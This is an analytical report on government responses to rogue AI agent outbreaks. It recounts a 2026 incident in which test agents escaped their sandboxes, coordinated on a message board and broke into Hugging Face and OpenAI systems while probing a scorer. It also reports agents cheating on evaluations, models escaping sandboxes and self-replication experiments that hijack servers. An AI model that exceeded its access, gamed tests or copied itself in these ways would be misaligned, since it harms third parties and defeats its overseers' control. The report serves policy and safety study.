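# Symptom-level and root-cause responses to a rogue AI agent outbreak

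## What a rogue agent outbreak is and how one comes about

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as code, browsers, accounts or payments. It is rogue when it acts outside what its developer and operator authorised, even if somebody can still shut it down. A rogue agent outbreak is an episode in which many rogue agents act on outside systems, or in which copies of an agent keep running and spreading without a responsible operator. An outbreak of the first kind happened in July 2026, when about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at another AI company, Hugging Face. The evidence for the second kind, in which a model copies itself from one hijacked server to the next, comes from experiments.

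Governments can respond to an outbreak by banning agents, licensing the hobbyists who run them, hunting down running copies, making providers of computing power check their customers, limiting the training of the most capable models, or making developers pay for harm. Some of these measures mainly clear up the current outbreak, while others change the conditions that would produce another. Telling which is which requires knowing how an outbreak comes about.

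Every agent runs on a model, which is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, that the developer sets by training. Anyone who has the weights and suitable chips can run the model. Some developers publish their weights ("open weights"), and after that nobody can recall them. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, and training one takes very large amounts of computing power. An agent also has a harness, which is ordinary software that passes the model's output to the tools and feeds the results back to the model.

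### The chain of causes

An outbreak that does harm has roughly this history:

1. A developer trains a capable model.
2. The model acquires a tendency to overstep its task, or a person tells it to.
3. The model gets out, through publication of the weights, theft, escape from a test environment, or loose use inside the company.
4. Agents running on it obtain computing power, and often money and accounts.
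5. They persist or multiply.
6. They do harm.

The second link is the least obvious, because no developer intends it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. The article attributes this to developers rewarding a model for convincing them that it has solved a problem. Cheating is sometimes the easiest way to convince them, so training reinforces it.

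Tendency is also separate from ability, as two experiments at the Shanghai AI Laboratory show. The first, reported in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), put 21 models in charge of an online service and asked them to keep it fast as traffic rose and fell. The instructions never mentioned copying, but the models were allowed to start extra copies of the service to handle the traffic. Qwen-2.5-72b and Claude Sonnet 4 both managed to copy themselves in every trial. The Qwen model made more copies than the job needed in all ten trials, and the Claude model did so in none.

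In the second experiment, an automated process kept shutting copies down. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 now exceeded three copies in 90% of trials. The 90% figure is easy to overinterpret, because an agent told to keep a service alive while something keeps shutting it down has a fair reason to start more copies, and the trials took place inside a cluster the agent was supposed to manage. Still, a model that looks restrained in one setting can look quite different in another, so it is hard to certify that the second link is absent.

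The third link can take several forms, some of which require no initiative from the model. The essay *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* introduces the term "rogue deployment" for a model running without its developer's safeguards, and lists the AI itself, rogue insiders and outside hackers as possible culprits, alone or together. If the model's weights are open, it doesn't have to escape and nobody has to steal it. A person who downloads such a model and prompts it to spread also supplies the second link.

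### Who can switch it off

The response depends most on where the model runs. The developer can stop all the agents if they run on its own servers, however much damage they are doing elsewhere. But if copies run on hardware that no responsible party controls, responders have to find and disable every one.

This fits a classification by Stix and colleagues (2025), described in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026). It sorts losses of control by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the consequences are to interrupt). A "deviation" is low on both. A severe loss of control is "bounded" if it is easy to interrupt and "strict" if it is hard to interrupt. An outbreak on the developer's servers is normally bounded at worst. Copies in the wild could cause a strict loss of control,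 especially if they form a self-sustaining population, in which existing copies produce new ones at least as fast as people remove them.

The word "normally" carries some weight there, because a switch only helps a developer who knows that there is something to switch off.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a platform where AI developers share models and datasets. The attackers were agents that OpenAI had put through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each task, an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and OpenAI intended them to have no internet access or contact with one another. It had also switched off many of its usual safeguards to find out what the models could do.

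The trouble began in training, two months earlier. According to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note for other agents in a shared internal software service on 12 May, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet through the same service. A team at OpenAI noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. On 4 July, heavy agent activity knocked the service out. The staff who handled the outage didn't know that agents had been leaving messages there. They rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the messages, and the tests resumed.

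METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what followed, and was written with a researcher from Redwood Research after six days on OpenAI's premises. On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. That evening one of them, stuck on an impossible task, set up a new message board and asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 had joined and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They divided up work, gave one another assignments and argued about tactics.

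On 9 July an agent broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. On 10 July another found Hugging Face credentials that their owners had left exposed on the internet. The attack on Hugging Face started on 11 July, and by that afternoon about 700 agents were taking part. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data and credentials for its internal messaging. Some agents that came across the board refused to join, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

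The attack wound down on 12 July because a large share of the agents' runs ended. METR could not establish why. OpenAI had noticed nothing by then, and from 13 to 19 July agents attacked OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 19 July a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual use of credentials, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July they connected the activity to the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI disclosed this publicly the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), citing OpenAI's talk at a security conference, reports that the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked. OpenAI then quarantined the weights of the internal research model behind most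 of the activity and delayed its frontier training runs.

Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI also names looking up solutions as a main reason for the attack. In METR's somewhat different reading, the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked. Most of the agents involved already had a way to produce the flag, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved any agent's score.

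The harm came from the second and third links in the chain together. OpenAI found that probing of off-limits systems became more frequent during a training run that fed into the research model, and that training then reinforced the behavior. The test also encouraged this behavior. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. But OpenAI reports that the tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the same test runs with the ordinary ChatGPT harness and instructions. It also says that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

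These are OpenAI's own findings about its own failure, and confirming them was outside METR's remit. OpenAI also tuned its monitor with hindsight for the review. Even if the hundredfold figure is right, the protection comes from the harness and the instructions, which are not part of the weights. Someone who stole the model, or downloaded a comparable one, would get the tendency without that protection. Better containment may help a lot with outbreaks on a developer's servers, although Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt security controls alone will be enough as agents improve. Containment at the developer has no effect on copies already running elsewhere.

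In a second 2026 case of the same kind, Mythos, a frontier model developed by Anthropic, found and exploited real vulnerabilities and escaped its sandbox. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), it did not transfer its weights or replicate.

### Copies in the wild

The standard account of the other kind of outbreak is the "rogue replication" threat model, which METR set out in November 2024. It treats autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. These agents have to obtain a model's weights, find machines to run them on, keep access to those machines, and use the machines to get more.

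A population of rogue agents that rents its computers has to earn more than the rent. One that hijacks them has to take over new machines at least as fast as the owners recover the old ones. Whether a population could do either is hard to estimate. Frontier-scale models also need expensive chips, which limits the number of places where a copy can run.

There is little evidence that agents can earn enough to sustain themselves. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) calls agents that pay for their own operation a near-term possibility and points to people who have tried using agents for trading and freelance work, but these attempts alone are weak evidence that the agents cover their costs.

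The evidence on copying is much better. RepliBench, a benchmark from 2025, splits replication into four skills: obtaining resources, getting model weights out, installing them on new machines, and persisting there. On 15 of its 20 task families, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the success rate on self-replication tests rises from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute adds that the improvement appears only in controlled and simplified environments. RepliBench also scores the skills separately, and an agent that has all of them may still fail to combine them. This often happened in Liu and colleagues' shutdown test, where most models could start extra copies, but 14 of the 21 configurations never managed to set up the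 separate deployment that would have put them out of reach.

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence in May 2026. They told an agent to break into a server, obtain its login details, and install a working model and its harness there. The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead.

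| Model | Released | Runs without refusal / all runs | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 / 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 / 43 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 / 40 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 / 50 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 85 / 127 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 / 82 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open weights) | | 47 / 124 | 19% |
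| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | | 48 / 59 | 33% |

The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused, which raises them most for models that refused often. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so it produced a copy in about 15% of all its runs.

The copies could copy themselves in turn. In one demonstration, the researchers gave a single prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. It spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes with no further human input. The last copy was working when the researchers ended the experiment. In the more controlled series with the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19% at the first jump to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. At 6%, a copy needs about 17 attempts on average to produce one successor.

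The targets were also easy to hack. Each had one simple, deliberately planted flaw, no further defences, and the right kind of chip. Real servers with suitable chips are scarcer, and their owners are likely to notice when something else is using them. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence of how fast a population would grow outside the laboratory. It does show that models can now complete the whole sequence of hacking and copying when someone asks them to, and that smaller open-weight models matched what one frontier developer's model had reached only weeks or months before. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its Astra models are newer than anything in the table.

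Air and colleagues describe how developers loosened their commitments on autonomous replication while models' measured ability to do it rose. Anthropic first listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, demoted it to a "checkpoint" in 2024, and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it from the category of risks that can hold up a release to a research category.

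As of early October 2026, the accounts above contain no confirmed self-sustaining population of rogue agents in the wild. OpenAI's account of July describes no copying of weights to outside machines, and the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Zhang and colleagues use the word "spontaneous" for their results, but they mean copying without an explicit instruction, in a job where adding copies was normal. By contrast, the "Rogue Replication Timeline", a fictional scenario for *AI 2027*, has the first self-replicating systems appear in mid-2026, after the open release of capable models, and reach about 100,000 instances by November.

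In an October 2026 review, Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies they examined had conflicting results. The rating describes the quality of the studies, not how likely autonomous replication is. It also covers only systems up to mid-2025, which came before the models that did best in the Palisade test. The review warns that in the most severe cases an incident may be impossible to detect or attribute. At OpenAI, 11 days passed between the first message on the July board and the alert, even though the agents were on the company's own machines and their reasoning was in its own logs.

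## How to tell whether a measure reaches the cause

A government measure reaches the root cause if it changes the conditions that produce outbreaks, so that the next one is rarer or milder than it would otherwise have been. This test assumes that everyone the measure applies to obeys it and that all of today's rogue agents are gone. A measure that fails the test is symptom-level, because it reduces the present rogue agents or their damage but leaves the conditions for another outbreak unchanged.

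Assuming full enforcement is generous, but it shows whether better enforcement would solve the problem. A takedown operation that misses half the copies needs more people or better tools. Those won't help if the operation finds every copy and the same laboratory produces a new outbreak a month later.

The classification of losses of control described earlier can be used to judge whether an outbreak is milder. In the original version, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, a "bounded" loss of control is difficult but still possible to contain, and "strict" covers only permanent events of the worst kind, such as human extinction. A measure that reduced a bounded loss of control to a deviation would pass the test even if outbreaks stayed just as frequent.

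It also matters whether the people who must comply with a measure were the source of the outbreak. OpenAI launched every agent in the July attack, as part of its own testing. Requiring hobbyists who run agents at home to hold a licence would not have changed the attack. Neither would an identity check on people who rent servers, because OpenAI would have passed it. But the next outbreak may have a different source. In Air and colleagues' replication experiment, some of the agents ran on weights that anyone can download, and a rule that bound only laboratories with closed models would not have covered them.

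### A population model

Some measures remove rogue agents, and others stop new ones from appearing. A small model helps compare the two. The model is original to this report, and its numbers are invented because nobody has measured how quickly rogue agents appear or are removed.

Let N be the number of rogue agents running. New ones appear at a rate of s per month, through leaks, escapes or people who launch them on purpose (seeding). Each existing agent produces b further agents per month (growth), and responders shut agents down at a rate of r per agent per month (removal). Then:

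dN/dt = s + (b − r)N

If r exceeds b, the population settles at s/(r − b), where removals balance new arrivals. Otherwise, it grows until it runs out of suitable machines.

If s = 10, b = 0.3 and r = 0.8, the population settles at 10/0.5 = 20 agents. One perfect sweep by responders would be a purely symptom-level measure, because it would set N to zero without changing any of the three rates. The population would be back to about 13 agents after two months and about 18 after five.

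Changes to the rates last longer. But better models should be better at copying themselves, so the copying rate b is unlikely to stay at 0.3. If b doubles every six months, it overtakes the removal rate r after about 8.5 months, and the population then grows despite removals.

| Change made today | Agents at today's settling point | Months until b overtakes r |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 8.5 |
| Double removal (r = 1.6) | about 8 | 14.5 |
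| Halve seeding (s = 5) | 10 | 8.5 |
| Halve growth once (b = 0.15) | about 15 | 14.5 |
| Slow b's doubling time to twelve months | 20 | 17 |

Slowing the improvement in models works better over time than doubling removal, although it looks useless if measures are judged by the number of agents today. By that standard, doubling removal is the best measure on the list. But doubling removal delays the crossover by six months, and only once, so responders would have to double their capacity again every six months to stay ahead for as long as the trend lasted. Lengthening b's doubling time from six months to twelve delays the crossover to about 17 months, and each later doubling of removal then delays it by twelve months instead of six.

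Halving seeding halves the population at every date but doesn't move the crossover. However, if seeding stops completely and no agents are left, the population stays at zero no matter how large b is.

A standing takedown force is symptom-level by the definition above, because it doesn't change the conditions that produce outbreaks, and its benefit shrinks as those conditions get worse. It is a hard case for the test because it does make the next outbreak smaller (8 agents instead of 20). Someone who cares only about the size of the next outbreak could reasonably disagree with the classification.

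No one knows how fast b actually rises, but there is some evidence that it does rise. *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (Vermes, 2026) reports that METR expects rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. In the model, more robust agents raise b and lower r for the same effort, so the crossover comes sooner. The steep rise in Air and colleagues' success rates for Claude models also suggests that b is rising, but a success rate per attempt can't exceed 100%, and it doesn't account for how many real servers are worth attacking.

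The model fits copies in the wild better than it fits the July group, which grew because agents recruited others that OpenAI had already launched. For 11 days, nobody at OpenAI was trying to remove the group. The model also treats all agents as equally harmful, although a few very capable ones could do more damage than hundreds of weak ones.

### Three accounts of the underlying risk

Nobody can apply the test without first saying which conditions would produce the next outbreak, and people disagree about that.

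**Capability is growing faster than alignment.** Alignment means getting a model to reliably pursue what its developers intend. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare AI developers with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire. NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft. They traced the fire to a probable cause, a worn wire near a leaky coolant line, and found that pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin had made it worse. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the moon did so. When a model misbehaves, by contrast, its developers retrain it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out what caused it. On this account, the next outbreak will come from a more capable model that its developers understand no better, and the remedy is to halt frontier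 development.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar start from a related premise in their 2026 bill, which would bar developers from building systems that surpass human cognition and performance.

OpenAI's July review is a partial counterexample, because the company traced the probing of off-limits systems to a particular training run. That is more diagnosis than Yudkowsky and Soares credited the industry with a year earlier. But finding where the behaviour became more common doesn't show what inside the model produces it or whether retraining has removed it.

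**Agents have too much authority on insecure systems.** Gleb Tsipursky, who helps organisations adopt AI, argues in Common Dreams that Congress can ask whether a model should have credentials, run code, reach the network or spend money without first deciding whether it is superintelligent. He wants controls to rise with authority, so that an agent with access to payroll or cloud infrastructure faces much stricter requirements than one that summarises memos. One of his reasons is that developers can argue for years about what counts as human-level performance, while whether a system can reach a protected database is a yes-or-no question.

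It is hard to tell whether a measure reaches the cause. OpenAI never meant the July agents to reach the internet, so a rule about the authority that developers grant would not have covered the authority these agents took for themselves. The account works only if it treats insecure systems as being as important as too much authority.

Stix and colleagues also focus on what surrounds the model: where people deploy it, what tools and resources it can reach, and which permissions it holds. They recommend giving it only the permissions each task requires. They take this approach partly because they think researchers understand models' capabilities and tendencies too poorly to base policy on them. They also doubt that anyone will fully resolve misalignment, and they expect even well-aligned systems to malfunction occasionally.

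Stix and colleagues predict that commercial and strategic pressure will keep expanding agents' permissions until AI systems have, or could obtain, enough access to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong. If they are right, a limit on permissions reaches the cause only as long as it withstands that pressure.

**Open weights spread irreversibly.** Once a developer publishes a model that can replicate, anyone can use it to start an outbreak at any later date, and deleting the running copies doesn't remove the published file. In the population model, each such release sets a minimum for s that never falls. The best evidence for this account is Air and colleagues' experiment with the downloadable Qwen models. The July activity isn't evidence for it, because most of that activity came from an unreleased model on OpenAI's own systems.

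The three accounts are compatible, but they lead to very different classifications of the same measures. A limit on frontier training reaches the cause if capability is outrunning alignment. If the cause is authority, the limit largely fails to address it, because today's models are already capable enough to break into real companies. If the cause is open weights, the limit helps with models that nobody has trained yet but does nothing about those people have already downloaded.

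Tsipursky considers a limit on agents' permissions a root-cause measure. Yudkowsky and Soares think it treats a symptom, because a sufficiently capable model will find a way around it. The limit also doesn't stop someone from downloading a model and granting it every permission on the machine.

A limit on publishing weights reaches the cause only if open weights are the root cause of the outbreak. Takedowns are the only measure that is easy to classify, because they treat symptoms under all three accounts of the cause.

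### Whether there is such a thing as a root cause

Many people who study accidents dislike the term "root cause", and their objection also applies to the chain of causes in the previous section. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, Richard Cook calls it "fundamentally wrong" to attribute an accident to a single root cause. Complex systems have many layers of defence, so a catastrophe takes several small failures at once, each necessary but not sufficient on its own. In his view, singling one out satisfies a social need to blame something specific.

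The July attack fits this description well. Impossible tasks, disabled safeguards, a training run that reinforced probing, a shared service where agents could leave messages, and exposed credentials all contributed. If any one of these had been missing, the attack might well not have happened.

*The complexity of failure* (Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr, 2011) traces the habit of looking for the broken part to a Newtonian view of the world, in which every effect has an identifiable cause of matching size. After an airliner crashed off New York, investigators searched for what they called the "eureka part" but never found it.

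Dekker and colleagues also describe a crash at Taipei, where a crew tried to take off from a closed runway. Investigators choose how far back to trace the causes of such a crash. They could stop at a burnt-out taxiway light, or go on to the fact that international rules on airport lighting didn't bind Taiwan, which is outside the United Nations for reasons that go back to the Chinese civil war. One could likewise trace the capability account back from training to competition between laboratories, and then to their investors.

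Sidney Dekker's chapter *Cause is Something You Construct* lists the pressures that affect what people choose to call the cause. People are frightened when they don't know why a system failed, they want to start on countermeasures, and some want to punish somebody.

Surfing Complexity's *Not causal chains, but interactions and adaptations* (2025) applies the objection to software and recommends that investigators study interactions instead of causes. Nancy Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) explains that this matters more than it used to because a growing number of losses happen when every part works as its designers intended. OpenAI's scorer, for example, worked as designed, but METR interprets much of the attack as a result of the agents' wrong assumption about it.

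The objection is a good one against anyone who claims to have found the single cause of the July outbreak. The test doesn't depend on finding one. It requires a stated risk and a comparison of what would happen with and without the measure. Several measures can pass, and a measure can pass by removing just one of six contributing causes. Each cause in the chain is a place to intervene, and an outbreak may require something to go wrong at every one.

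Even the critics think some remedies reach further than others. Cook writes that "end-of-the-chain measures do little to reduce the likelihood of further accidents". One reason he gives is that the flaws in a complex system keep changing, so an exact repeat was already very unlikely.

Leveson distinguishes the events of an accident, the conditions that led to them, and the systemic factors that allowed those conditions to arise, such as production pressure or poor learning from earlier incidents. She expects addressing the systemic factors to bring the broadest benefit. In the July case, revoking the exposed credentials addresses a condition. A systemic factor is that one team at OpenAI knew in late May that agents were leaving messages in the shared service, but the staff who rebuilt it in July did not know this. Sharing such findings between teams would also help with incidents very different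 from the one in July.

The comparison also doesn't require anyone to foresee the next outbreak in detail. *Beyond Normal Accidents* argues that engineers usually can't predict every accident scenario in a complex system, but can still prevent whole classes of accident by analysing its hazards. Removing a hazard generally works better than adding backups.

The objection still partly holds, because comparing the two futures takes judgement, and people with different accounts of the risk will judge differently. Cook also warns that remedies added after an accident usually make a system more complex and more tightly connected, which creates new ways for it to fail. For example, an emergency switch that could shut down every large data centre in a country would itself be a valuable target for hacking. So anyone applying the test has to ask how the next outbreak would go with the measure in place,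 including its side effects.

### Why symptom-level measures can still be worth having

Symptom-level measures reduce current harm and give responders more time. Suppose that a law to slow b's doubling time to twelve months takes a year to come into force. In the example above, b overtakes an unchanged r after 8.5 months, so the law comes too late. If responders double removal at the start, r is still higher than b when the law takes effect, and the crossover moves to month 17. Neither measure alone would delay the crossover that long.

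Unlike measures aimed at the cause, removal is also useful whichever account of the underlying risk is right. A government unsure whether to blame capability, authority or open weights therefore has a good reason to fund removal.

How long containment helps depends on what responders do while it is in place. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response into containment, which cuts agents off from the data centres, networks and power they need, and neutralisation, which eliminates the threat before anyone restores those services. In the model, containment lowers b temporarily. If responders lift it without neutralising the threat, b returns to its old value as soon as the machines come back on. Hostile agents might also leave dormant copies behind, in which case N never reached zero.

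Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers, similar to trading halts on stock markets, for accidental losses of control. He thinks governments could introduce them now with little political difficulty. For hostile systems, he recommends measures that escalate step by step, and preparing those requires national-security authorisation.

He also argues for rebuilding infrastructure, for example with hardware that only humans can authorise, so that an otherwise unrecoverable outbreak would be very damaging but recoverable. He considers this politically easier than pausing AI development. It is more than a symptom-level response because it changes the conditions in which an outbreak would occur, making the next one milder. He suggests that such defences would also deter an AI system from attempting a takeover, but this is speculative because it assumes the system would weigh its chances.

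*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), written for RAND, offers a more general case for limiting damage by applying sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to AI. Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unforeseeable ways and that have little slack to catch errors. Companies are now adding fast, unpredictable agents to systems that are already like this, so Jackson expects a steady run of AI accidents despite any efforts to prevent them. If he is right, no measure will eliminate these accidents, and the ability to absorb damage will remain useful indefinitely.

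Jackson writes about futures between abundance and extinction, in which a country gets hurt and recovers. Yudkowsky and Soares think the decisive case lies outside that range. They argue that humanity has essentially lost once a rogue superintelligence exists, so there is no recovery to plan for. They would presumably grant that takedowns work against weaker agents, but they disagree with Jackson about whether the worst outbreak would leave anyone able to carry one out.

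The table below shows where each candidate measure falls on the chain of causes and gives a judgement on whether it would reach the cause under each account of the underlying risk. The judgements assume that everyone a measure applies to complies fully.

| Measure | Link in the chain | What it changes in the model | If capability is outrunning alignment | If agents have too much authority | If open weights are the problem |
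|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on frontier training | 1: training | How fast b rises | Yes | No | Partly: models not yet trained |
| Developer liability | 1 to 3, through developers' incentives | s | Partly | Partly | Partly: before publication |
| Limits on publishing weights | 3: the model gets out | s | No | No | Yes, for models not yet published |
| Limits on agents' permissions | 3 and 4: use, and access to resources | s and b | No | Yes | No |
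| Ban on autonomous agents | 2 and 3: instructions and use | s | No | Yes, if it covers developers' own tests | Partly: where the ban applies |
| Licences for hobbyists | 2 and 3: instructions and use | s | No | Partly | Partly: where licences apply |
| Customer checks by compute providers | 4: computing power | b | No, unless they help enforce training limits | Partly | Partly: rented machines only |
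| Hardening of outside systems | 4 and 6: hijacked machines, and harm | b, and damage per agent | No | Yes | Partly |
| Takedown campaigns | 5: persistence and copying | N once, or r if permanent | No | No | No |
| Emergency shutdown orders | 5 and 6: persistence and harm | r, and b while they last | No | No | No |

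## Bans on autonomous agents and licences for hobbyists

One way to reduce the number of rogue agents is to have fewer people run agents. A government can ban all agents, ban a particular product, or deny agents particular powers, such as the use of a login or a bank card. It can also require people to have a licence to run an agent. Each rule needs a workable definition and a way to find violations. Its effect depends on how many people comply and what the rest do instead.

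### Prohibiting autonomous agents outright

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for a ban. It was written at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into the following year. The paper sorts AI systems into five levels by how much the model decides. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model picks between paths that a programmer wrote. At the third, it chooses a tool and the inputs to it, and at the fourth it also decides whether to keep going. At the fifth, it writes new code and runs it. The paper calls only the fifth level "fully autonomous" and argues that nobody should develop it.

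The argument for a ban depends on who controls the code. Up to the fourth level of autonomy, the developer decides which functions the agent can call and can remove a dangerous one, for example by blocking contact with third parties. But an agent that writes its own code can build the missing function. Steps that look safe one at a time can also combine into something harmful, and nobody can list all the combinations in advance.

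Mitchell and colleagues examined how increasing autonomy affects 14 values, such as privacy, efficiency and truthfulness. Risks to privacy, safety and security grow with each level of autonomy, as do some benefits, including how much the agent helps. But they find no clear benefit in the last step to full autonomy, and think systems that leave people some control offer a better balance of risks and benefits. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error.

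The July attack fits this argument well, since OpenAI had meant its agents to have no internet access and they found a way to get it. But the review of values is a reasoned judgement based on other people's writing, not on a count of incidents, so it doesn't show that the danger jumps when an agent starts writing code rather than when it gets a network connection.

Fully autonomous agents are also hard to define. The paper's table of levels defines them as agents that create and execute new code, which covers any coding assistant that runs the program it has just written. Elsewhere the paper adds "beyond predefined constraints", which would exempt the coding assistant. But then the classification depends on whether the constraints hold, and people may learn that only afterwards. The July agents were nominally within constraints until they got out. A law could ban systems that are *capable*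 of exceeding their constraints, which would have covered OpenAI's model, but regulators would then need a reliable test for that capability. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, uses six separate axes, which suggests that a single line will be hard to draw.

How easily violations can be detected depends on whether the law bans developing such agents or running them. Few companies train frontier models, and inspectors could visit them, but anyone with a decent computer can run an agent. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) gives some idea of what an inspector could detect over the internet. Ollama is a program for running open-weight models on one's own machine. The researchers scanned the whole IPv4 address space, the older and more common kind of internet address, every day for a year. They found Ollama responding at 152,137 addresses and recorded which models each one had installed.

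The scan finds only machines whose owners have left them open to the internet. An owner who blocks outside connections disappears from the results and can keep running the model. The scan also can't show whether an agent or a person chatting is using the model.

The closest evidence on compliance comes from workplaces. In a survey of 227 American office workers who use AI, 48.3% admitted knowingly breaking their employer's AI policy (IT Brew, *Employees know about company AI policies, but break them anyway*). Lack of clarity wasn't the main reason, because 63% said the policy was clear to them. *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools* (Hale, 2026) puts the share using unapproved tools at two-thirds. Security vendors have an interest in such numbers, and the surveys cover all AI tools, most of them far less powerful than an autonomous agent. A criminal penalty would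 probably deter more people than an office policy, but a government, unlike an employer, doesn't own the machines it would have to check.

A ban could lead some owners to hide their agents, which could cancel out the benefit of others obeying it. David Shepherd of the software company Ivanti argues in *When AI assistants go rogue* that bans drive use underground, and cites his company's finding that nearly a third of workers who use generative AI hide it from their employer. Suppose that a ban halves seeding in the population model from the previous section, from 10 new rogue agents a month to 5. If nothing else changes, the population settles at 10 agents instead of 20. But if the remaining owners also hide their machines and stop reporting trouble, the removal rate might fall from 0.8 to 0.55. The population would then settle at 5/(0.55 − 0.3) = 20, the same as without the ban, and would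 start to grow uncontrollably after about five months instead of eight and a half. These numbers are invented, but they show that a ban can make matters worse even if half the people obey it.

### Banning one product: OpenClaw

Banning a named product, as happened with OpenClaw in 2026, avoids most of the trouble with definitions. OpenClaw is a free AI agent that people install on their own computers and connect to their email, messages and other accounts. An Austrian programmer first released it in November 2025. Its code is open, so anyone can change it.

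Employers were the first to restrict OpenClaw. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*, quoting Wired, reports that Jason Grad told the 20 employees of his startup to keep it off all company hardware. An executive at Meta told his team they could lose their jobs for running it on work laptops. In February the South Korean companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun restricted it too, according to Financial News (2026). Kakao said in a notice that it was restricting OpenClaw on its internal network and work devices to protect company information.

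China followed in March. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) reports that state agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices about OpenClaw. Some notices banned the software from office computers and from personal phones on the company network, and one person said that the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Others only required approval before use. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the industry ministry's vulnerability database also published security guidelines and that the central bank warned about AI in finance.

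Some people removed the software. The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026) describes paid uninstallation services on Chinese resale sites. But overall use doesn't seem to have fallen. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea* reports that use kept growing despite the warnings. *After the Party* (2026), a study of the public registry where people share OpenClaw add-ons ("skills"), found that the number of skills nearly doubled between March and July. By August, observers had reported about 500,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet, according to ASTELD.

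None of these figures measures the effect of the restrictions. The registry contains what people have published, which may differ from what they use. Nobody has compared restricted organisations with similar unrestricted ones. A rule about office computers can also succeed on those computers while the total number of agents keeps rising. Those who imposed it were probably trying to protect their own data rather than reduce the number of agents in the world.

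The Chinese case shows displacement more clearly. While Beijing was sending out notices, Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax were offering their own versions of OpenClaw with one-click installation, and local governments from Shenzhen to Wuxi were advertising subsidies for startups that built on it. A ban on OpenClaw by name would not cover MiniMax's MaxClaw. Armstrong recounts in *Openclaw just showed how fast your workforce can outrun your controls* that the original program itself went from Clawdbot to Moltbot to OpenClaw within days. He also points out that it runs on the user's own machine, so there may be no logs of what it did.

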